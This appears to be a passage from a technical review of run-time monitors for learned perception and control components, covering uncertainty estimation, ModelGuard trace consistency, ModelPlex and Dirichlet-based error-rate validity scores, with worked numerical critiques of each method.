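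Klein describes another last-layer method, which he helped Steger and colleagues develop. They attach several output layers, or heads, to one backbone and add a term to the training loss that pushes the heads' predictions apart. They apply this term to images other than the ordinary training images, such as altered pictures that no longer show any class, because applying it to the ordinary ones would make the network uncertain where it should be confident.

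Klein reproduces their test on a set of digits, some of which are deliberately ambiguous. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from clear digits and from ambiguous digits, along with the ECE.

| Method | Unfamiliar against clear | Unfamiliar against ambiguous | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.977 | 0.761 | 2.8% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.984 | 0.932 | 2.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.990 | 0.939 | 5.0% |
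| Heads pushed apart on the training digits | 0.993 | 0.954 | 1.2% |
| Heads pushed apart on other characters | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.2% |
| DDU | 0.998 | 1.000 | 2.8% |

The single network separated unfamiliar images from clear digits almost as well as the others, but it often confused unfamiliar images with ambiguous ones. Sampling weights helped most with that distinction. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the single network, perhaps because averaging differing predictions lowers the top probability. DDU, which samples no weights and instead measures how typical a single network's features are, was best at detecting unfamiliar images. These results are for small greyscale digits, and the methods could rank differently on road scenes.

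### The cost per camera frame

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Take a network that needs 10 milliseconds for one pass, of which the last layer accounts for 0.1. If the passes run one after another, the costs are:

| Method | What varies | Work per frame | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | Which units are off | 30 full passes | 300 ms |
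| Deep ensemble of five | Separately trained weights | 5 full passes | 50 ms |
| Laplace over all weights, 30 samples | Weights drawn from a Gaussian | 30 full passes | 300 ms |
| Bayesian last layer, 30 samples | Last-layer weights | 1 backbone pass, 30 last layers | 12.9 ms |

Only the last-layer method fits within the 33 milliseconds. Dropout can take nearly as little computation if the network uses it only before the last layer, as in the rotated-digit test, because the earlier layers then give the same result on every pass. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can also run at the same time, so they take no longer than one pass. That requires hardware with enough spare capacity, and the total computation is still 30 times that of one pass. An ensemble also has to store every network's weights, while dropout stores only one set.

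Klein timed several methods on the ARM Cortex-A76, a processor core for embedded devices, using LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. For a batch of 128 pictures, one network took 2.55 milliseconds, one backbone with ten heads took 2.96, and ten separate networks took 25.49. A camera delivers frames one at a time, however, and a single picture took the ten-headed network 0.27 milliseconds, about 12 times its average per picture in the batch. Detectors for driving are thousands of times larger than LeNet-5, so the ratios between methods are more useful here than the times. The ratios also depend on the network. In a very small one, ten heads tripled the number of operations.

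The probabilistic forward pass saves time by replacing sampling with a formula. It treats every weight and every unit's output as Gaussian and computes means and variances through the network in one pass. On the same processor, with ten pictures, Klein measured 3.9 milliseconds for this method and 801 for 30 sampled passes, a 206-fold speedup. But he had compiled and tuned the formula for the processor, while the sampled passes ran in a general-purpose research library. A compiled ordinary network took 0.35 milliseconds, so 30 passes of it would take about 10, excluding the time needed to draw the weights. Compared with those compiled passes, the formula is less than three times as fast as sampling and takes as long as about 11 ordinary passes.

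### When samples agree and are wrong

The networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture and training images, so they can make the same mistakes. In the test on letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An alarm based on disagreement would be least likely to go off on that letter, even though no digit is the right answer.

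Networks with different weights can also compute nearly the same function, and adding more of them then provides little new information. Some approximations make this worse by covering only a small part of the posterior. A common one gives each weight its own Gaussian around a single setting of the weights and misses other settings that fit the data equally well. Klein suggests that separately trained networks sometimes do better because they can end up at several of these settings.

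Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers generally become more confident as an input moves away from the training data along a ray. Once every sampled network is nearly certain, the average entropy is close to zero, and the mutual information depends only on which classes the networks predict. It is 0.69 nats if their predictions split evenly between two classes and zero if they all predict the same class.

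Grefsrud and colleagues found that the networks in an ensemble, or those sampled by Monte Carlo dropout, can agree almost completely far from the training data. Most of the training points lay within about 30 units of the origin, and they tested both methods at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units. The spread of the predicted probabilities was close to zero in both ranges, whether the networks had trained on 250 points or 10,000. A Gaussian process classifier did become less certain far from the data. The data had only two features, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing from the results.

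Gal and Ghahramani had found the opposite on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, where the spread of estimates from a ReLU network with dropout grew beyond the end of the training data. The difference may come from the softmax. Their network estimated a number, and estimates that follow different straight lines keep moving apart. In a classifier, suppose two sampled networks have logit gaps of 2 and 4, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98. Ten times farther out, the gaps might be 20 and 40. They now differ by 20 instead of 2, but both probabilities are almost exactly 1. This suggests that a monitor for a classifier should record the spread of both the logits and the probabilities.

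### Why accurate sampling can do worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the approximations were the only problem by sampling the posterior more accurately, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method is slow, and even for small networks the experiments took several hours on eight data-centre graphics processors.

The accurate samples did well on familiar images and badly on altered ones. The Bayesian average of a 20-layer network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network. One version of the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing on handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, while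 an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues trace the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edges are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so every value of the weight fits the data equally well, and its posterior is the same as its prior. In each sample, that weight is therefore a random draw from the prior.

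Suppose 100 such pixels feed into one unit and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1. On a clean digit, these pixels contribute nothing. If fog raises them all to 0.5, their total contribution varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.5, and this noise passes to the later layers. Standard training of a single network usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes unused weights toward zero. The edge pixels then have little effect on the network's output, even in fog.

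The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant in the training data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. Weights of (1, 1) and (3, −1) then give the same result on every training image, because both pairs add up to 2. On a new image with pixel values of 1 and 0, they give 1 and 3. The posterior includes both pairs, but a penalty on the sum of squares strongly favours (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2 rather than 10. Random noise breaks such patterns in most images, while shifting or rotating a picture mostly preserves them. This fits the results, in which the Bayesian average was weakest on noise and most competitive on rotated, shifted and stretched digits.

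Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because each member is trained in the standard way, and Monte Carlo dropout also modifies standard training. So the two methods can be more robust than accurate posterior sampling, partly because they don't sample the unconstrained weights from the prior. Without the penalty, however, unused weights stay at their random starting values.

These results concern the accuracy of the averaged prediction, which matters most if the machine acts on the average. For a monitor, random weights on newly bright pixels could be useful, since they make the samples disagree when the image has changed in a new way. But those pixels may not affect a machine that acts on a single network, in which case the alarm is false. An ensemble can instead miss a real problem, because if all its members ignore a part of the image that never varied in training, they will also ignore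 it when it starts to matter.

### Proposed remedies and the current debate

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights a covariance of $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the training images have variance $\sigma^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma^2 + \epsilon$. If the images never vary in a direction, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so samples can't differ much in that direction. This prior made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles, but the average still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast. The prior also removes most of the disagreement between samples that a monitor might have used to detect new kinds of variation. Concentrating the posterior more tightly around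 the best-fitting weights helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with brightness changes, and made little difference on average.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the opposite choice in that trade-off. They argue that an input unlike the training data should make the prediction less certain, and they let the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. They object that in the standard approach a new input leaves the posterior unchanged. The posterior over the weights does stay the same, but the spread of the predictions can still change from one image to the next, as the two-pixel example shows.

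Slavutsky and Blei's stronger argument is that distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether a model will fail. If a classifier divides inputs at some point on a line and its training inputs all lie near that point, it can do well on distant inputs because they are easy. If the training inputs all lie at the two extremes, the dividing point is uncertain and the classifier may fail in the middle. Slavutsky and Blei therefore draw many small random subsets of the training data to imitate shifts, and train a second network to produce a suitable distribution over the last layer's weights for each input.

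Their method was more accurate than three distance-based methods in all six image experiments, but the experiments don't show how well it would work as a monitor. On real images they compared accuracy rather than the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and they didn't include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. In the tests with blur and altered contrast, 10% of the training images already had the same alteration as the test images, whereas a machine operating in fog for the first time would have no such examples in its training data.

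Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still disagree about how far to trust weight sampling under distribution shift. Klein calls deep ensembles the empirical state of the art for large models, while Grefsrud and colleagues found almost no spread far from the data in their small examples. Both could be right if ensembles work well on moderately unfamiliar images and fail on very unfamiliar ones, but neither study tests that directly on camera images.

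Other work aims to reduce the computation needed to find the posterior. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* presents a method for computing a Gaussian posterior in a single pass through the data, with a constant amount of computation per example. That could let a machine update its weights as it collects labelled data. The method wouldn't by itself fix the failure Izmailov and colleagues found, which came from combining an accurate posterior with an unsuitable prior.

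## Sampling parameters to explain an observed trace

ModelGuard, a program by Carpenter and colleagues, samples the unknown parameters in a model of the machine rather than a network's weights. If no parameter values let the model reproduce a recorded trace closely enough, the model is wrong for that stretch of operation, and a safety proof based on it may not apply.

### Earlier model invalidation

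Control engineers often call this kind of check model invalidation. Halder and Bhattacharya (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* that some of them consider "validation" a misnomer because validating a model would take infinitely many experiments. A single trace that the model can't produce is enough to reject it.

Most earlier methods depend on the form of the model's equations. Carpenter and colleagues list methods for linear systems, polynomial equations and systems that switch between several linear rules. Many of them turn the check into a convex optimization problem, where a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. Neural networks generally lack that structure. With some of these methods, a negative answer can mean either that the model is invalid or that the search failed.

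*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) doesn't need equations for the system. It assumes a limit on how fast the system's output can change with its input, and uses recorded data to bound the output. Suppose the output was 0.3 at an input of 0.5, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of input. At an input of 0.6, leaving noise aside, the output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so a new observation of 0.7 rules the model out. An observation of 0.4 would fall within the bounds, but it wouldn't show that the trace is consistent with the system, because the bounds are usually wider than the system's real behaviour.

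### Trace consistency and elimination neighbourhoods

ModelGuard needs a copy of the model that it can run, a range for each unknown parameter, and a limit on how fast the model's output changes. It doesn't need to know how the model works inside. For recorded inputs $u$ and outputs $y$, the smallest error the model can achieve is

$$h(u, y) = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \|G(x, u) - y\|_\infty$$

Here $x$ is a choice of parameter values from the allowed range $\mathcal{X}$, and $G(x, u)$ is the model's output for that choice. The double bars stand for the largest single difference, so if the model misses three recorded positions by 0.001, 0.004 and 0.002, the error is 0.004. A trace is consistent with the model if $h(u, y)$ is at most $\epsilon$, the acceptable error, and inconsistent otherwise.

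Finding the exact minimum can be very hard, so ModelGuard tries parameter values at random. If one of them gives an error of at most $\epsilon$, the trace is consistent and the search ends. If a sample fails, the limit on the rate of change lets the program rule out its neighbours as well. That limit is the Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$\|G(x_1, u) - G(x_2, u)\|_\infty \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_\infty$$

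Moving a distance $d$ through the parameter space can reduce the error by at most $Ld$. If a sample's error is $e$, no point closer than

$$r = \frac{e - \epsilon}{L}$$

can bring the error down to $\epsilon$. Carpenter and colleagues call this region the elimination neighbourhood. Its shape is an interval for one parameter, a square for two and a cube for three. The parameter coverage is the share of the whole parameter space that the neighbourhoods of all the samples rule out together.

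For one parameter between 0 and 1, with $L = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a sample whose error is 0.6, the radius is $(0.6 - 0.1)/10 = 0.05$. If the sample is away from the edges, it rules out an interval 0.1 wide, or 10% of the range. With ten such parameters, a sample with the same error rules out $0.1^{10}$ of the space, or one part in ten billion.

The neighbourhoods also shrink where the model nearly fits. In the one-parameter example, a sample with an error of 0.11 rules out only 0.2% of the range. A trace that the model misses narrowly therefore takes much longer to rule out than one it misses by a wide margin.

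### From exact coverage to a probabilistic bound

A fixed grid is the simplest way to cover the space. Each grid point stands for the cell around it, and the program rules out a cell if the error at its centre is large enough. With cells 0.02 wide, one parameter's range contains 50 cells, but a ten-parameter space contains almost $10^{17}$.

Random samples with elimination neighbourhoods make better use of large errors, but the neighbourhoods overlap. Computing their exact coverage takes up to $K^2$ comparisons for $K$ samples, or a trillion for a million samples. ModelGuard therefore estimates the coverage from the neighbourhoods' sizes, without working out where they overlap.

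The estimate starts from the chance that a random sample covers a given point $x$. If $x$ has a neighbourhood of radius $r$, a point at distance $s$ has one of radius at least $r - s$, which reaches back to $x$ if $s$ is less than $r/2$. The points that close to $x$ fill a cube with sides of length $r$. With $n$ parameters and a parameter space of volume $V$, the cube's share of the space is

$$\hat{R}_x = \frac{r^n}{V}$$

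A random sample covers $x$ with a probability of at least $\hat{R}_x$, so $K$ samples all miss it with a probability of at most $(1 - \hat{R}_x)^K$. If $\hat{R}_x$ is 0.05 everywhere and $K$ is 100, that comes to 0.6%. Averaging this probability over the samples themselves gives an estimate of the share of the space that remains uncovered. ModelGuard's confidence is then

$$\gamma = 1 - a\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(1 - \hat{R}_{x_k}\bigr)^K + c\right), \qquad a = \frac{1 - \beta}{\delta - \beta}, \qquad \beta = 2e^{-2Kc^2}$$

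The margin $c$ allows for sampling error in the average. The factor $a$ turns the average into a lower bound on coverage. The probability that this bound exceeds the true coverage is meant to be at most $\delta$, the overconfidence risk.

The value of $c$ printed in the paper makes $\beta$ equal to $\delta$, so computing $a$ requires dividing by zero, but the proof allows other values of $c$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.005$, $a$ is about 22. A million samples can then support a confidence of at most 0.96, and ten thousand at most 0.62. With a thousand samples, the bound is negative and gives no information. $\hat{R}_x$ can also be too large near the edge of the parameter space, where part of the cube lies outside it.

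To save memory, the program rounds each share $\hat{R}_x$ down to a multiple of $1/D$ and keeps only a count for each value. Rounding down is safe but can reduce small shares to zero. In the ten-parameter example, $\hat{R}_x$ is about one part in ten trillion, so it rounds to zero unless $D$ is larger than ten trillion.

ModelGuard updates its verdict and confidence after every sample, so an engineer can stop it at any time and use the current result. However, the proof assumes that the number of samples is fixed in advance. Stopping as soon as the confidence passes 0.9 gives the estimate many chances to be too high, which raises the risk above $\delta$. One remedy is to choose ten stopping points beforehand and allow a risk of $\delta/10$ at each.

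### What the two verdicts mean

"Consistent" means that at least one set of parameter values fits the trace. This verdict doesn't depend on $L$ or $\delta$, but the parameter values that fit may not be the true ones. In the Mountain Car study by Carpenter and colleagues, the program samples a position and a velocity and compares the model with two successive positions. With two unknowns and two observations, almost any pair of positions up to 0.07 apart, the largest step the car can take, will fit. A steeper hill changes the velocity by at most an extra 0.001 per step, which a slightly different starting velocity can offset.

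A constant perception error can go undetected in the same way. If a network's estimates of both positions are 0.25 too high, a starting position 0.25 higher usually fits them equally well. A longer trace makes the error easier to detect, because the pull of gravity depends on where the car is.

The test also does not account for how often each outcome occurs. If the model's errors used to be close to zero and now always lie just below $\epsilon$, every trace is still consistent. Halder and Bhattacharya make a related objection to methods that check only whether outputs fall in a permitted set, since two systems can produce the same range of outputs with very different frequencies. They compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. This requires many measured outputs at each point in time,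 but a single run of one machine usually provides only one.

A confidence of 0.9 in an "inconsistent" result means that at least 90% of the parameter space, by volume, can't explain the trace. It doesn't mean a 90% probability that the model is wrong, and the machine's true state may lie in the other 10% of the space.

Even when the model is right, most parameter values don't explain the trace. In Mountain Car, an acceptable error of 0.005 allows a range of about 0.01 in position and 0.01 in velocity. The full ranges are 1.8 and 0.14, so only about 0.04% of the parameter space explains a typical noise-free trace. Coverage could therefore pass 99% before any sample landed in that region.

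The failure of many random samples is more useful evidence. If a fraction $q$ of the parameter space fits the trace, $K$ samples all miss it with probability $(1 - q)^K$. With $q = 1\%$ and $K = 299$, this is just under 5%. So after 299 failures, an engineer can conclude at a 5% risk that at least 99% of the space is inconsistent with the trace. This argument requires no Lipschitz constant and works equally well for one parameter or ten. It also meets Carpenter and colleagues' definition of confidence, at a sample count where their own bound gives no information.

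About 0.04% of the parameter space fits the Mountain Car trace, and 25,000 random samples would miss all of it only about once in 20,000 tries. A trace that only just fits would leave a smaller region, which random samples could miss more easily. Ruling out a region with certainty, however small the area of good fits might be, still requires the Lipschitz constant and an exact calculation of coverage.

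### Choosing the Lipschitz constant and the acceptable error

Any $L$ at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant is safe to use, but overestimating the constant slows the search. Doubling $L$ halves the radius of every neighbourhood, which divides its volume by 4 for two parameters, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. The underwater vehicle in the second case study has four parameters and an $L$ of 64, and a sample with an error of 1 rules out about 1% of the parameter space. If $L$ were 128, the same sample would rule out 0.06%.

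If $L$ is too small, the neighbourhoods are too large and may include values that fit, so the stated coverage can be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues point to LipSDP, a program that computes bounds on $L$ for neural networks, and to training methods that limit $L$. Jin and colleagues estimate $L$ from the steepest change between any two recorded points, after allowing for noise. This estimate can be too low if the recordings miss the steepest part of the system's behaviour. They call the estimate's accuracy crucial and use a result from learning theory to look for guarantees that it is right with high probability.

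The acceptable error $\epsilon$ determines how much mismatch counts as normal. With a small value, ordinary sensor noise causes false alarms, while a large value lets real faults go undetected. The same $\epsilon$ applies to every output, whatever its units. For the underwater vehicle, $\epsilon$ is 0.19, which allows an error of 0.19 radians (about 11 degrees) in each heading and 0.19 in each speed, where speeds range from 0.514 to 2.5.

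Carpenter and colleagues don't explain how they chose their values of $\epsilon$. For a safety monitor, the natural choice would be the error bound that the proof assumes. An inconsistent trace would then show that some assumption had failed.

### Three case studies

Carpenter and colleagues tested ModelGuard on three neural network models, using a desktop computer. The Mountain Car and underwater vehicle traces came from simulators. For the third model, they used lidar readings from the F1tenth, a small autonomous racing car, driving along a real hallway.

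| | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle | Model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns sampled | Position and velocity | Four internal quantities with no physical meaning | Two position coordinates and heading |
| Inputs | One throttle setting | Four heading and four speed commands | None |
| Outputs compared | Two successive positions | Five headings and five speeds | 21 lidar distances |
| Lipschitz constant | 3.47 | 64 | 64 |
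| Acceptable error | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.1948 |
| Consistent traces | 20 of 40 | 21 of 36 | 55 of 88 |
| Average time per sample | 2.16 µs | 4.82 µs | 10.60 µs |
| Average confidence on inconsistent traces | Above 0.9 | Above 0.8 | 0.6 |

In all three studies, finding a fit took less than half a second. At the average speeds in the table, half a second is enough for about 230,000 samples of the Mountain Car model, 100,000 of the underwater vehicle and 47,000 of the model car. Showing with high confidence that a trace was inconsistent took orders of magnitude more samples, and Carpenter and colleagues consider this too slow to do at run time.

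The model car's lidar distances, for example, run from −1 to 1, so the error can't exceed 2. Even at that maximum, one sample rules out less than 0.0004% of the parameter space, and full coverage would take at least 260,000 samples. At a more ordinary error of 0.5, full coverage would take at least 54 million samples and more than nine minutes. The confidence passed 0.9 on many of the inconsistent traces, but slow progress on the others lowered the average to 0.6.

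The grid method eventually overtook ModelGuard on Mountain Car, which has only two parameters and therefore a manageable number of cells. It made little progress on the other two models.

The verdicts are harder to assess. Half of the Mountain Car traces had added noise and half were judged inconsistent, but Carpenter and colleagues don't report whether these were the same traces. For the underwater vehicle, 18 of the 36 traces came from runs with a damaged fin. Since 21 traces were judged consistent, at least three of those must have come from damaged runs.

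Ruchkin and colleagues used ModelGuard as one of several monitors, and their study provides a better test because they recorded whether the assumption held. On Mountain Car, ModelGuard used the last six observations to detect a steeper hill or other mismatch with the assumed model, with an AUROC of 0.764. On the underwater vehicle, it used the last four to detect violations of the corresponding assumption, which a stuck fin violates, with an AUROC of 0.676. Both results are better than chance but too weak to rely on the monitor alone. The monitor also tended to give extreme values, which made it hard to calibrate.

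Only the model car study comes close to perception. The Mountain Car version has no camera, and the underwater vehicle's model predicts how the craft responds to commands. The model car's network predicts the lidar distances for a given position and heading, so it imitates the perception loop's sensor, $g$, rather than its perception network, $h$. An inconsistent reading is one that the sensor would not produce anywhere in the mapped hallway, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether another network would misread it.

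Because the real lidar sometimes lost rays, Carpenter and colleagues dropped the four largest of the 21 differences before taking the maximum. A new obstacle that altered at most four rays would therefore not change the verdict. ModelGuard also checks each reading separately, so consecutive scans can fit positions at opposite ends of the hallway. Using a camera instead of the lidar would require a model that predicts whole images and has a usable Lipschitz constant.

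Carpenter and colleagues suggest that, during driving, a trace be treated as probably inconsistent if ModelGuard hasn't found a fit after a short time. They applied this idea to four runs of the model car, two that turned successfully and two that crashed into a wall. An alarm triggered when more than two thirds of a one-second window was inconsistent would have given about three seconds' warning of a crash. This alarm relies on failed searches rather than parameter coverage. The result is encouraging, but the threshold was hypothetical and four runs are too few to estimate how often the alarm would fail.

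### ModelPlex and the link to a proof

A consistent trace doesn't by itself show that a machine is safe, because the parameter values that fit it may lie outside the region the safety proof covers. Mitsch and Platzer (2014), in *ModelPlex*, had already connected the run-time check to the safety proof for models with explicit equations. They use a theorem prover to turn the proof's own model into a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly at run time.

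Their running example is a water tank. Suppose it holds 10 units and the controller acts at least every 2 seconds. At a level of 4, the proof allows an inflow of up to (10 − 4)/2 = 3 units per second, since even 2 seconds at that rate only fills the tank. ModelPlex produces three checks:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. An inflow of 3.5 would fail, and a backup controller would take over.
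- The model monitor checks whether the model explains the change from one reading to the next. After 1.5 seconds at an inflow of 2, the level should be 7, so a reading of 7.4 would fail.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the command stays safe until the next control step even if the tank departs from the model by a stated amount.

If the machine starts in a state that the proof covers and every pair of successive readings passes the model monitor, the proof guarantees that the latest state is safe. The prediction monitor is needed because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no such guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit.

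Exact equations would set off constant false alarms, so the model also includes limits on sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbances. The resulting formulas have 32 operators for the water tank, 1,111 for a cruise control system and 19,850 for a speed-limit system. Checking a formula takes time proportional to its length and requires no sampling.

ModelPlex needs equations that a theorem prover can handle, while ModelGuard can use any model that runs and has a known Lipschitz constant. Both can miss a steady perception error. Suppose a network reads the tank's level as 5 when it is really 9. The controller may choose an inflow of 2, and after 1.5 seconds the network reads 8, exactly as the model predicts. But the true level would be 12, and the tank would have overflowed. The proof covers sensor errors only up to an assumed limit, and a monitor that receives the same wrong readings can't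 detect that the error exceeds it.

### Later work with probabilities

More recent work on monitoring and certification also uses probabilistic models. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites ModelPlex alongside earlier monitors based on Markov models, which give each possible next state a probability instead of only allowing or forbidding it.

*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) is closer to ModelGuard in its use of sampled parameters. A barrier certificate is a function that marks out a region the system can't leave. The method computes a candidate certificate and tests it on parameter values drawn from the posterior. If the candidate passes every test, then with confidence at least $1 - \beta$, it holds for the true system with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $\beta$ is the risk of having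 drawn an unrepresentative sample. Testing more samples strengthens the guarantee but makes it more likely that one will violate the certificate.

ModelGuard's coverage gives equal weight to every part of the parameter space, however implausible. Sampling from a posterior instead weights each part by its probability given the data, so engineers can estimate how likely the certificate is to hold. That estimate depends on the prior and the form of the model. Engineers also run the test before deployment, so it wouldn't detect a later change in the system unless they repeated it with new data.

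## Sampling perception error rates from a posterior

Peper and colleagues sample the perception component's error rates to estimate whether they are still within the ranges that a safety proof assumes. This check accounts for how often each error occurs, which ModelGuard's test of trace consistency does not.

### From error counts to ranges

For Mountain Car, positions are divided into steps of 0.05 and velocities into steps of 0.005, which makes 1,008 cells. The car is placed in each cell, 100 noisy pictures are taken, and the network's position errors are sorted into eleven bins.

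If 39 of the 100 errors fall in one bin, the true rate is probably near 39% but could be higher or lower. Each bin therefore gets a Clopper–Pearson interval, a conservative confidence interval for a proportion. For $n$ errors out of $m$ in a bin, with $N$ bins and a risk $\alpha$ of being wrong, the limits are

$$\text{lower} = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2N};\, n,\, m-n+1\right), \qquad \text{upper} = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2N};\, n+1,\, m-n\right)$$

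where $B^{-1}$ gives quantiles of the beta distribution. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 39 errors in 100 give a range of about 26% to 54%. An empty bin has a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of $1 - (\alpha/2N)^{1/m}$, or 5.9%.

As printed, the algorithm computes ranges only for bins that occur in a cell's data. Empty bins also need a range, with an upper limit of 5.9%, or the model could assign an error zero probability just because it did not appear in 100 pictures. Dividing $\alpha$ by $N$ also covers only the eleven bins of one cell. At a risk of 5% per cell, up to 50 of the 1,008 cells could be expected to have a true rate outside its range. Covering all the cells at once requires dividing $\alpha$ by 1,008 as well, which raises the upper limit for an empty bin to 12.2%.

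### Verifying safety over every rate in the ranges

The ranges go into an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities. A Markov decision process adds choices, which here represent the detail that the cells leave out. A car could be anywhere in its cell, so its next step could end in any of several cells. An IMDP also replaces each fixed probability with a range. A program called a probabilistic model checker then finds the lowest probability of success over all the choices and all the rates in the ranges.

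Suppose a cell has three possible errors, and the car's chance of reaching the goal depends on which one occurs:

| Error | Range for its rate | Chance of success afterwards | Worst-case rate | Best-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60–80% | 0.99 | 60% | 80% |
| Medium | 10–30% | 0.90 | 25% | 15% |
| Large | 5–15% | 0.50 | 15% | 5% |

The rates must add up to 100%, so the worst case has as many large errors as possible and then as many medium ones as the total allows. The chance of success is 0.894 in the worst case and 0.952 in the best. *DARSY* (2026) defines this family of models so that the worst-case rates may differ each time the system returns to the same state. The bound therefore holds even if the error rates drift during a journey, as long as they stay in the ranges.

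Peper and colleagues find the possible next cells by running the controller and the equations of motion from the corners of each cell. This method could miss an action the controller takes only in the middle of a cell. In their tests, however, the model covered all of the system's recorded behaviour. It was also very conservative, allowing about five times as many transitions as the real system made.

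For Mountain Car, the reported success probability is at least 0.9991 from two starting states: position 0.2 with velocity 0.07, and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. In both, the car is high on the right-hand hill and close to full speed. Under the equations of motion, it reaches the goal at position 0.45 within five steps from either state, even at full reverse thrust, so these two bounds can't show whether the network's estimates are good enough.

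### Updating the rates in new surroundings

A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to lists of rates that add up to 1. It has one parameter per bin, which works like a count, and updating it only requires adding the new counts to the old parameters. Peper and colleagues start with every parameter set to 1, which treats all lists of rates as equally plausible.

In their example, the network makes 28 estimates in one cell of the new surroundings, with errors of 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 in the first five bins and none in the other six:

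| Bin | New count | Observed share | Posterior parameter | Average rate under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 10.7% | 4 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 25.0% | 8 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 11 | 39.3% | 12 | 30.8% |
| 5 | 7 | 25.0% | 8 | 20.5% |
| 6 to 11, each | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.6% |

The parameters add up to 39, of which 11 come from the prior. The seven empty bins have a combined average rate of 18%, although no errors fell in them.

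The method then draws many lists of rates from this posterior and checks each list against the old ranges. A list is valid only if all eleven rates fall within their old ranges. If 700 of 1,000 lists are valid, the cell's validity score is 0.70.

The paper doesn't give the old ranges for this cell, but suppose they came from 100 pictures with the same error proportions, so that nothing has changed. Each of the seven empty bins then has an upper limit of 5.9%, and only 46% of lists drawn from the posterior keep all seven below it. The cell's score is therefore at most 0.46, and the other four bins will lower it further. With 280 new estimates in the same proportions, practically every list would keep those seven bins below the limit. So a low score can come from a shift or from a shortage of data.

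A smaller $\alpha$ widens the ranges, which raises the validity score but weakens the safety bound because wider ranges allow a more severe worst case. At $\alpha = 0.001$, for example, the limit for an empty bin is 9.5% instead of 5.9%.

### The test with shifted data

Peper and colleagues used a simulated agent with no camera to test whether the score detects shifts. The agent starts at one corner of a square and has to get within 2 units of a goal at (10, 10) in under 100 steps without hitting the far walls. It knows its own position exactly but gets only noisy estimates of the goal's position. They created a shift by adding a constant bias to those estimates, and collected 1,000 trajectories in each environment.

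| Environments | Bias | Success rate | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four without a shift | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ten with a shift | 2.45 to 3.00 | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0.00 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but these shifts are easy to detect. The bias is larger than the radius of the goal area, and the agent fails about half the time or more. Its success rate alone would separate the groups equally well.

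Peper and colleagues counted an environment as out-of-distribution only if its measured success rate was clearly below the model's predicted range of 58% to 100%. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't label those environments either way. A validity score would be most useful for these shifts, but the test provides no false-alarm or missed-alarm rates for them.

They report no validity scores for Mountain Car under a shift. They show images with heavier noise, but their 50 validation episodes used the same noise level as the training data. The only evidence that the score detects a shift therefore comes from a system that doesn't process images.

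### From cell scores to a guarantee

The reported score is the median over all cells that the new trajectories visit, and the other cells get no score. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest score usually comes from a cell with very few data points. But the goal-reaching agent's space has 576 cells, and 280 of them could score zero while the median stayed at 0.7. If the network fails only on a particular stretch of track, the median may not change.

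Their second theorem states that if the new system lies within the old ranges with a certain probability, the old safety bound holds for the new system with at least that probability. Every cell must be inside its ranges at the same time, so a good median is not enough. Peper and colleagues describe the theorem as covering their most conservative method, which takes the minimum score over cells, but even the minimum overstates the probability that all cells are inside. Because each cell has a separate posterior, that probability is the product of the scores. If all 576 cells scored 0.99, the product would be 0.3%.

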